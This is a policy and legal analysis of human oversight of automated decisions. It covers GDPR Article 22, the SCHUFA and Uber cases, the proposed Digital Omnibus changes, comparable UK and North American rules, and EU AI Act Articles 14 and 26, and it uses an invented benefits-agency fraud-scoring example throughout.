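# Human oversight of automated decisions: what AI regulation should require

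## What human oversight of automated decisions is and why laws require it

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. Welfare agencies use such systems to check who is eligible for a benefit, banks use them to approve credit, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Some systems use patterns learned from past data, while others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Either kind can stop a payment that someone needs for rent.

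In human oversight, an organisation assigns people to monitor an automated decision-making system and its outputs and to step in to prevent harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists more tasks, including detecting inaccurate outputs, recognising failures, spotting malicious manipulation and judging whether an outcome is fair. These tasks require different skills. Someone who is good at noticing a mistyped income figure may have neither the training nor the authority to say whether a fraud check treats people fairly.

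In decision support, the system gives a score or a recommendation and a person formally decides. In the invented example used throughout this report, a benefits agency scores 100,000 claims a year for fraud, and its software flags 5,000 of them for suspension. 1,000 of these flags are wrong, meaning the claimant did nothing to justify losing the money. A caseworker must confirm each flag before payment stops. The caseworker is therefore the reviewer, the person who checks individual outputs.

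Officially, the agency's software only supports decisions that a caseworker makes. But a caseworker who confirmed all 5,000 flags without reading the claims would be right four times out of five, and would cut off 1,000 people who were entitled to their benefits. Nobody reviews the other 95,000 claims, so the caseworker never sees any fraud the software missed.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the unread-confirmation problem quasi-automation, which means including a person as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process. One of Wagner's cases is the police search of air passengers. Software combines passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates how likely each traveller is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they search. They can in theory ignore a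 flag, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely in practice, partly because the police also use each search to test whether the software is picking the right people, and a skipped search spoils the test. Officers also have little time to think. The EU border agency Frontex has put the average at 12 seconds per traveller. The evidence that officers follow every flag is fairly thin, since Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the practice and has no count of searches, but the incentives all favour following them.

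Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The person overseeing the system has little time, few qualifications or little support, lacks relevant information, or has to adapt to the system when it should adapt to them. Heavy personal liability is another sign, since it suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame. The last sign is that the person lacks the authority to change the outcome or almost never uses it.

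A reviewer's agreement rate can be interpreted only alongside the system's error rate. In the benefits agency, a flawless caseworker would overturn 1,000 of the 5,000 flags, or 20%. If the software improved until only 50 flags were wrong, the same caseworker would agree with it 99% of the time and, on that number alone, would look like a rubber stamp.

The EDPS uses Wagner's term more loosely, for human decisions made under the influence of a recommendation. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This looser sense covers nearly all decision support, because recommendations are meant to influence decisions. Wagner's narrower sense is more useful to a regulator. But the EDPS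 sensibly concludes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and build its safeguards accordingly.

Special legal protections for automated decisions often apply only when no person takes part, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person who changes nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare advertising a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and complain that the phrase conveys almost nothing about what the human does.

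### Approving, monitoring and being in command

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are meant to capture a real difference. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains it most clearly, by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is "in the loop". If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is "on the loop", monitoring the process and able to step in.

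The benefits agency has a gate, since no payment stops without a caseworker's signature. Suppose the agency changed its procedure so that every flagged claim lapsed after 48 hours unless a caseworker objected. The staff, screens and software could stay the same, but the caseworker would now be a switch, and if they were off sick for a week, that week's suspensions would go unreviewed. Baum and Laux are right, in this respect, to treat the change as one of kind, although an influential scale of automation levels puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only slightly in degree.

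Someone else decides whether the agency uses the score, for which claims, at what threshold, and when to switch it off. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, examined at length in Koulu's *Human Control over Automation* (2020), call this person "in command". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar role, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the agency this would be a director, who may never open a file but can make changes no caseworker can, such as raising the threshold so that the software flags 2,000 people next year.

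Writers use these labels inconsistently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies "in the loop" to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, which would include many of Baum and Laux's switches. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) uses "out of the loop" for a person who reviews a decision on request after it has taken effect, while others use the phrase for a process with no human in it. Anyone drafting a rule would do better to avoid these labels and state what the person may change and what happens if they do nothing.

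A person's position in the process also does not guarantee the quality of their work. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, so a caseworker who signs everything without reading it still counts as a gate, even though the decisions are quasi-automated.

### Four reasons, four different jobs

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human in the loop might play and urge lawmakers to specify which they want. Arguments for oversight rely mainly on four reasons, which call for the human to do different jobs.

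The most familiar reason for human oversight is that people catch the machine's mistakes. To do this, the reviewer needs evidence that the software did not have or did not weigh properly, enough time to look at it, and the skill to tell a wrong flag from a right one. Success can be measured by counting how many of the 1,000 wrong flags the caseworker overturns and how many of the 4,000 right ones they overturn by mistake. This reason is also the most vulnerable to contrary evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. If a reviewer makes the results worse, error correction is not a reason to keep one.

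A different argument is that a person can treat the claimant as an individual. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who asks why may discover that the student has an undiagnosed learning disability or cares for siblings, and can extend a deadline. The teacher needs a conversation and the discretion to depart from the standard rule, even though no one has made an arithmetical error. Similarly, the agency's caseworker would have to hear from the claimant before the money stops, and have permission to leave a payment running even where the flag is technically right. This is in tension with the first job, because discretion makes decisions less uniform and gives a reviewer's prejudices more influence.

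Legitimacy is harder to define. Koulu quotes the philosopher John Danaher's view that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it. An expert who corrected every error out of sight would not meet this standard, because the claimant needs reasons they can follow and someone to argue with. Much of the participation could also happen earlier, when a legislature or public body debates whether to score claimants for fraud at all. Koulu suspects that the real function of human control in EU policy may be to provide this kind of legitimacy, since much research shows that people monitor automation poorly. If so, the problem is that a show of control can make a procedure look legitimate without protecting anyone.

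Finally, a person or an organisation should be answerable for the decision, because a court cannot hold software liable. But the blame can fall on whoever is closest to the decision. Koulu cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. Our caseworker, who signed 1,000 wrongful suspensions and had no say over the model, could easily become one. Wagner argues that liability should follow real influence, which would put most of it on the agency. Lazcoz and de Hert likewise see human intervention mainly as a way for the organisation to comply with the law and prove that it does. Accountability therefore requires records and an overseer senior enough to change the system.

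A law that requires only "human oversight" therefore leaves open the main question of what role the human should play. One person might conceivably be the careful reviewer, the sympathetic listener, the official who gives reasons and the accountable director, but a caseworker with a queue of 5,000 flagged cases is unlikely to fill all four roles.

### From a right to refuse to a duty to design

The reasons for requiring human oversight in European law have changed over time. Article 15 of the European Union's first general data protection law, *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), gave people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces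 this rule to a French statute of 1978.

The European Commission, which drafted the directive, had given two explanations. In 1990 it worried that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that an official might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate responsibility. This second concern is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. But a literal reader of the final text could say that a decision involving such an official is not "solely" automated. Bygrave avoided this result by interpreting a decision as solely automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes final.

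Few people relied on Article 15, which Lazcoz and de Hert describe as rarely enforced and easily circumvented. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the idea in Article 22 and spelled out a right to human intervention for some of the automated decisions it permits.

An expert group appointed by the Commission wrote the 2019 guidelines, which were not binding. The group presented oversight mainly as a way to protect human autonomy. It described the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command positions, but acknowledged that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission gave an example close to our agency's work: only a human should be able to reject an application for social security benefits.

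The AI Act of 2024 made oversight a binding requirement for high-risk systems, which face the strictest conditions of any systems the Act permits. Under Article 14, the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the stated purpose of oversight no longer includes autonomy and is now to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. While the 1995 directive gave individuals a right to object to being judged by a machine, the AI Act places a duty on companies before an individual has applied for anything.

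### Three sources of harm

What oversight can do about those risks depends on where the harm comes from. Sometimes the system malfunctions. For example, a software update might make the agency's system count one month's wages twice, so that honest claimants appear to have hidden income. A caseworker who checks a flagged claim against the payslips can catch the error, and repeated errors of this kind should lead the agency to check the update.

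In other cases the system is sound but people use it wrongly. A housing office might use the fraud scores to decide who gets an emergency flat, though nobody built or tested them for that purpose. The caseworker who confirms suspensions would never know, so preventing this falls to whoever controls access to the scores and trains the staff.

The third source is a system that violates rights even though it works as designed and staff follow the instructions. Suppose the agency's specification adds points to the fraud score of anyone born abroad. The caseworker opens the file of a claimant born abroad, finds unreported income, and correctly confirms the flag. A claimant born in the country who made the same omission is among the 95,000 whom nobody checks. The selection is discriminatory, and would remain so even if the caseworker caught all 1,000 wrong flags.

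An automated system can cause harm even when it works as specified. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. The algorithm did what Ofqual had specified, though whether it breached anyone's legal rights is a separate question. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

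Article 14 allows for such cases. Its text, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), covers risks from a system's intended use as well as from reasonably foreseeable misuse. But it is difficult to find an overseer who can act on those risks. Koulu observes that the EU's early policy papers attributed the problems of AI to the technology itself, and hardly at all to the developers and institutions behind it. Having a person watch the system is a natural remedy if the technology is at fault, but a much weaker one if the system is doing what that person's employer wants.

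The agency's 1,000 wrong flags are not clearly a malfunction either. If the agency bought the software knowing that one flag in five would be wrong, the software is working as specified. A caseworker can still correct wrong flags one case at a time, but only someone in command can decide that one wrong flag in five is too many.

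## Deciding whether a person was really involved in a decision

When a law's protections cover only automated decisions, a claimant has those special rights only if no caseworker was meaningfully involved in the decision. A regulator must settle that question before anyone counts how many errors the caseworker catches. Lawyers call this test "meaningful involvement", and a caseworker who confirms decisions as a formality fails it.

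### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article operates as a general prohibition. An organisation must therefore comply even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests that someone has to object first.

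A regulator applying Article 22 must first establish that there was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and courts have read it broadly enough to include some scores. The decision must also have serious effects. Stopping a benefit easily qualifies because it changes what the claimant is legally owed. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example. Article 22 makes no exception for decisions that help the person. On a literal reading, it covers the 95,000 claims that our agency's software does not flag, if payments continue because there was no flag, although those claimants have little reason to sue.

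Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 to stop organisations from avoiding the article with superficial human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In their central example, quoted in Zwenne (2022), an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation. The decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. An agency would therefore fall outside Article 22 if its caseworker read the payslips and the claimant's letter before suspending a payment, but not if the caseworker looked only at the score.

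A solely automated decision with serious effects is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health. Our agency has no contract with claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent, so it would need a statute that authorises automated suspensions and provides suitable safeguards.

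Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review before a decision takes effect can take the case outside Article 22, while review afterwards is a remedy for someone already subject to an automated decision. Levitina notes that the guidelines' requirement that review be meaningful applies equally to both. She also identifies a weakness in the GDPR, which makes organisations answerable for providing a reviewer but sets no quality requirements for the reviewer's work.

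### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since it was the bank that refused the loan.

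The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lack protection. An applicant could not use Article 22 against the company that knew how the score worked, and although she could question the bank, it often would not know how the score was calculated.

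The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. How often decisions follow the score is therefore relevant evidence, but the judgment leaves open whether it is enough alone. The judgment also changes what a regulator has to investigate. Before SCHUFA, an organisation could point to the employee who signed the refusal, but the regulator can now ask how much that employee relied on a score produced elsewhere.

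The ruling also complicates some popular compliance advice. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, argues that the duty under Article 22 falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, and that no contract can shift meaningful involvement to a supplier. This is sound advice for a company that buys software and runs it on its own customers. But a supplier that calculates scores for its own business, as SCHUFA does, can itself be making the decision, which leaves both companies with a compliance problem.

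The litigation over Austria's job-centre algorithm shows how the same reasoning applies inside a single organisation. The public employment service (AMS) built a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups with high, medium and low prospects. A jobseeker's group affected what support they could get. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final assignment. Our caseworker is in a similar position, because the same public body produces the score and employs the person who is supposed to question it.

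Austria's data protection authority banned the system in 2020, partly because it feared that advisers would routinely adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because advisers made the final decision. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside that ruling. It held that the calculation could itself be the automated decision if it largely determined the assignment, even though an adviser had the formal power to decide. The judges sent the case back for findings on how much the result actually influenced the assignment.

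This question is hard to answer for the AMS, and for any organisation that has not yet launched its system, because there is no record of what reviewers do. Instructions telling advisers to think for themselves are evidence of what the organisation intended, but only weak evidence of what advisers will do when many people are waiting to be seen.

### Uber's reviewers, and the cases that had none

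The best-documented disputes over whether a human reviewer was involved in name only concern Uber. Several drivers whose accounts it had closed on suspicion of fraud sued in Amsterdam. Uber answered that a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and the district court accepted this in March 2021. The court also held that an automatic block at the start of an investigation was too temporary to have a significant effect.

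The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the risk team in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic when it closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber had not spoken to the drivers beforehand. The ruling gave them a right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions, but Uber was slow to provide it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), a court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

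The appeal judgment is useful to a regulator because the court put the burden of proof on the company. Uber had employees and a procedure, and it explained how the two fitted together, but it lacked evidence that anyone had exercised independent judgment in these particular cases. The guidelines do not expressly require a reviewer to talk to the driver, but doing so is one of the few ways to learn something that is not in the fraud software's data.

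In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August and calls the fine the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud. Low customer ratings could also trigger a temporary block and, if they persisted, a permanent one. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two violations: the automated decisions themselves and the failure to tell drivers enough about them. It adds that Uber has stopped both practices and appealed, and that no court has yet issued a final judgment.

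The French authority, which had received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. It says the effects were significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money. This reasoning covers temporary blocks as well as permanent ones, unlike the district court's view in 2021. The regulators seem to have the better argument, because losing two weeks' income seriously affects a driver even if the account is restored, just as losing a month's benefit seriously affects a claimant.

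The fine offers less guidance on nominal reviewers than its size suggests. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports the view of the authority's deputy chair that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, and Hennis reports Uber's reply that people are involved in them today. The 2026 decision did not have to settle whether those people make any difference, which was the question before the Court of Appeal in 2023. A company that read only the headlines might conclude that it just needs someone to approve each automated decision.

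### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would state when an organisation may take a solely automated decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. The three exceptions would become permitted grounds, but the contract ground would apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

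EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a critique by a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. The network argues that turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions weakens the article as a safeguard. It also warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

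The change to the contract ground matters more than the switch from prohibition to permission. At present, a bank that could employ loan officers will struggle to show that it needs to decide without them. Under the Commission's wording, their availability would no longer count against the bank. The effect of the switch to permission is less certain. The list of grounds stays the same, but courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read these grounds less narrowly once they are no longer exceptions.

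The looser contract ground would also let a bank lawfully automate its refusals, so the bank would have less reason to pretend that an employee makes them. Applicants would at least have an acknowledged right to human intervention afterwards, but nobody would have to look at an application before it was refused. Nothing would change for our benefits agency, because it has no contract with its claimants.

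The Council, which represents the member states, moved back towards the existing text. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first compromise draft that no longer included the proposal to weaken Article 22. By April, however, the compromise put the looser reading of contractual necessity into recital 38, a paragraph of the preamble, while preserving the prohibition with limited exemptions, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), took the same approach in that recital.

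A recital can guide a court's interpretation but cannot override the article it introduces. A bank relying on recital 38 would therefore have a respectable argument but could still lose. People on the other side of the debate are unhappy with this too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's approach to the package as a whole, saying that it "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power with regulators.

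The Council of the European Union announced its agreed position on the package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, the existing Article 22 and its case law apply.

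### Tests in the UK, North America and Canada's federal government

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

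The Act also relaxes the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. For most personal data, an organisation can make these decisions on an ordinary legal basis, provided that it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, which matters to a benefits agency because a disability claim contains a lot of health information.

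In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The guidance predates the Act, but these expectations fit the new wording well and make the test more specific.

California has the most precise test for human involvement. In 2025 its privacy regulator finalised rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January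 2027 to comply. They must then give notice before using it, explain it on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human with power to overturn the decision.

Earlier drafts of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that is a key factor in it. The regulator dropped this provision after businesses objected that it was too broad. The final rules are easier to apply, but they also give businesses an obvious reason to have a person act on the score so that the rules don't apply.

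Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has a broader trigger. As passed, it covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including those that only assist a human but can alter the outcome. A person who receives an adverse decision can appeal it, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and the Act has been a target for amendment since it passed, so a company should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 definitions.

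Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but generally not private companies. It treats a system that assists an official's judgment the same as one that replaces it. Departments rate each system's impact from Level I to Level IV. At Levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

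| Rule | What the person must know | What the person must do | What the person must be able to change | What follows if nobody meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and 2017 guidelines | Enough to judge the decision competently | Consider all relevant data, including factors beyond the score | The decision | Prohibition, unless an exception applies |
| UK: 2025 Act and regulator's guidance | Enough to interpret the recommendation | Weigh the recommendation and other relevant factors | The outcome, against the recommendation if necessary | Permission with safeguards; stricter rules for sensitive data |
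| California: 2025 rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision, on the basis of that analysis | Notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out |
| Colorado: 2024 Act as passed | No specific requirement | Review adverse decisions on appeal, where technically feasible | The adverse decision, on appeal | Duties apply with or without a human decision-maker |
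| Canada: federal directive | How the system works, through training | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | The final decision at those levels | Duties apply with or without a human decision-maker |

None of these tests sets a minimum time for each case, a maximum agreement rate or a level of accuracy. The European, British and Californian rules differ little on what a proper reviewer does and far more on what an organisation loses without one.

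### Why a nominal reviewer is attractive

Suppose our agency has no statute authorising automated suspensions. It can lobby for one, which may take years, or employ a reviewer. A careful review might take an hour per flag. At 5,000 flags a year, that is 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs, whereas thirty seconds per flag would take about 42 hours. If either kind of review takes the agency outside Article 22, it can choose the thirty-second review, which protects nobody, and save nearly three salaries.

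Article 22 is also linked to duties to tell people that an automated decision exists and how it works. Levitina points out that an organisation that reads these duties narrowly can add a reviewer and then not mention the automation at all. Claimants who do not know about the fraud score will not challenge the caseworker's role in confirming it, so a regulator may never receive a complaint.

Courts have made this strategy riskier. After SCHUFA, an employee's signature does not prove that the employee made the decision, and after the Amsterdam judgment a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did. But enforcement is slow and depends on someone noticing. The French drivers complained in 2020 and the Dutch authority issued its fine in 2026, even though there was no human reviewer to complicate the case.

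One remedy is to make fewer duties depend on whether a person was really involved. Levitina proposes always telling people about automation and how much of the decision a human makes. Canada and Colorado partly do this by applying duties to systems that only assist. An organisation then gains much less from adding a nominal reviewer, because most of the duties still apply. Critics object that a broad rule is expensive because it can cover a lot of ordinary software, and this complaint led California to narrow its rules. When a decision can stop somebody's income, telling them that a computer scored their claim seems a small expense.

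### The caseworker who confirms 99% of flags

Suppose the agency's caseworker confirms 4,950 of the 5,000 flags and overrides 50. Since 1,000 flags are wrong, at least 950 people lose money they are entitled to, even if every override is correct. This is a poor result, but the legal test for whether the caseworker was involved does not directly depend on results.

Under the EU guidelines, a regulator would look at how the caseworker worked. If the caseworker spent 30 seconds on each claim and saw only the score, the suspensions are solely automated and the agency needs a statute authorizing them. If the caseworker opened the payslips, heard from claimants and was free to disagree with the score, the involvement could be meaningful despite the 950 errors, because even a conscientious reviewer can make many mistakes.

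The SCHUFA test suggests a harsher answer, because a suspension follows the flag 99% of the time, which looks very much like drawing strongly on it. But taken literally, the test would also rule out the flawless caseworker with better software, who agrees just as often because only 50 flags are wrong.

"Draws strongly" is most sensibly read as referring to the reason for the decision. A regulator should ask whether the evidence in the file would have justified the suspension without the score. It would have in all 4,950 of the flawless caseworker's cases, but often not in those of the caseworker who confirmed 950 wrong flags. When it would not have, something other than the evidence must have persuaded the caseworker. The agreement rate can therefore justify opening an investigation, but it should not decide the outcome. The agency should have to produce the files, because it has them and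 the claimant does not.

In Britain, the same facts would raise the same question about meaningful involvement. An agency that failed the test could often continue by adding the statutory safeguards, unless the score used health data or other sensitive information. California's rules would not apply to the agency, because they cover only businesses. A Californian lender with a 99% confirmation rate would have to show that its staff understood the scores, analysed other information and could overrule the scores.

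The directive would still apply to a Canadian federal department whatever its caseworker did. If the department rated the fraud system at Level III, a person would have to make the final decision on each suspension, but at Level II the department could remove the caseworker entirely.

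## What the EU AI Act requires and which risks it has in view

An organisation can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a human reviewer a real part in making it. Under the EU's AI Act, however, adding a reviewer does not exempt a high-risk system from the requirements, and human oversight is itself one of them. The Act is less clear about what the overseer should look for, because its stated aim for oversight is much broader than the abilities it requires providers to support.

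### Which systems need oversight

The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. If our benefits agency flagged claims using only rules that a programmer wrote, the software would probably fall outside the Act, though Article 22 could still apply. The Act does cover a scoring model that the supplier trained on past fraud cases.

An AI system can fall into the high-risk category in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential public services. The list includes judging whether people are eligible for public benefits, so it very probably also covers a score that can stop a benefit.

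According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a caseworker make every decision does not change how the agency's system is classified, because it does not change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance one that only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The amount of human work can help to show that the risk is not significant. But the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, as the agency's score does. Splitting the software into modules would not help the supplier either, since the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

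*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that these exemptions leave a gap. Providers decide for themselves whether their tool merely supports a human assessment, and no authority checks that decision before launch. But a tool that only comments on a finished assessment can persuade an official to change it. If the provider wrongly treats the tool as exempt, the official loses the Act's safeguard against over-reliance, which applies only to high-risk systems.

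The guidelines are not binding and appear to still be in draft as of early December 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would close on 23 July and that the European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do, so a supplier designing a review screen today has little official advice on Article 14.

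### When the rules start

The high-risk rules will start later than planned. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, as Mayer Brown (2026) reports. It is separate from the unfinished proposal to rewrite Article 22. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026
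- 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, instead of 2 August 2027

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for deployers' duties. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards providers could follow to show compliance were late.

In general, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already in use only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If our agency's software is already running and its design stays much the same, claimants may have to wait until then for the Act's protections, six years after it entered into force.

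The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is binding yet, and there is no case law on either, so any account of how they will work is partly a prediction.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight in this sense therefore begins after someone has chosen what the system will measure. In the earlier example of discrimination, the decision to add points for birth abroad comes before this oversight begins and falls under the Act's separate rules on risk management and data.

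Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether from intended use or foreseeable misuse. Oversight is particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so a provider should not use it to excuse poor data or an inaccurate model.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Our agency's supplier might display the claimant's payslips next to the score and tell the agency how much training caseworkers need. Either way, the supplier identifies the measures before the system goes on the market, and possibly before it knows how many caseworkers the agency employs.

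Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
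- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

This paragraph requires the provider to make oversight possible. It does not oblige a caseworker to use any of the five abilities, or require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Under Article 14 alone, the agency could let flagged claims lapse automatically and have someone monitor the results, provided that this was adequate for the risk.

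The exception is paragraph 5, which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is less demanding than it sounds. According to *Recital 73* of the preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the two can be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of the two verifications in its logs may be enough. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, the rule does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

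### What Article 26 adds for deployers

Article 26 requires the agency to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency is otherwise free to organise its staff. No provision limits how many flags a caseworker may handle in a day, so an agency that allows thirty seconds per flag breaks the rule only if a regulator can show that this is inadequate support.

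Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them, which partly meets the rule Levitina proposed for all automated decisions. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for this assessment.

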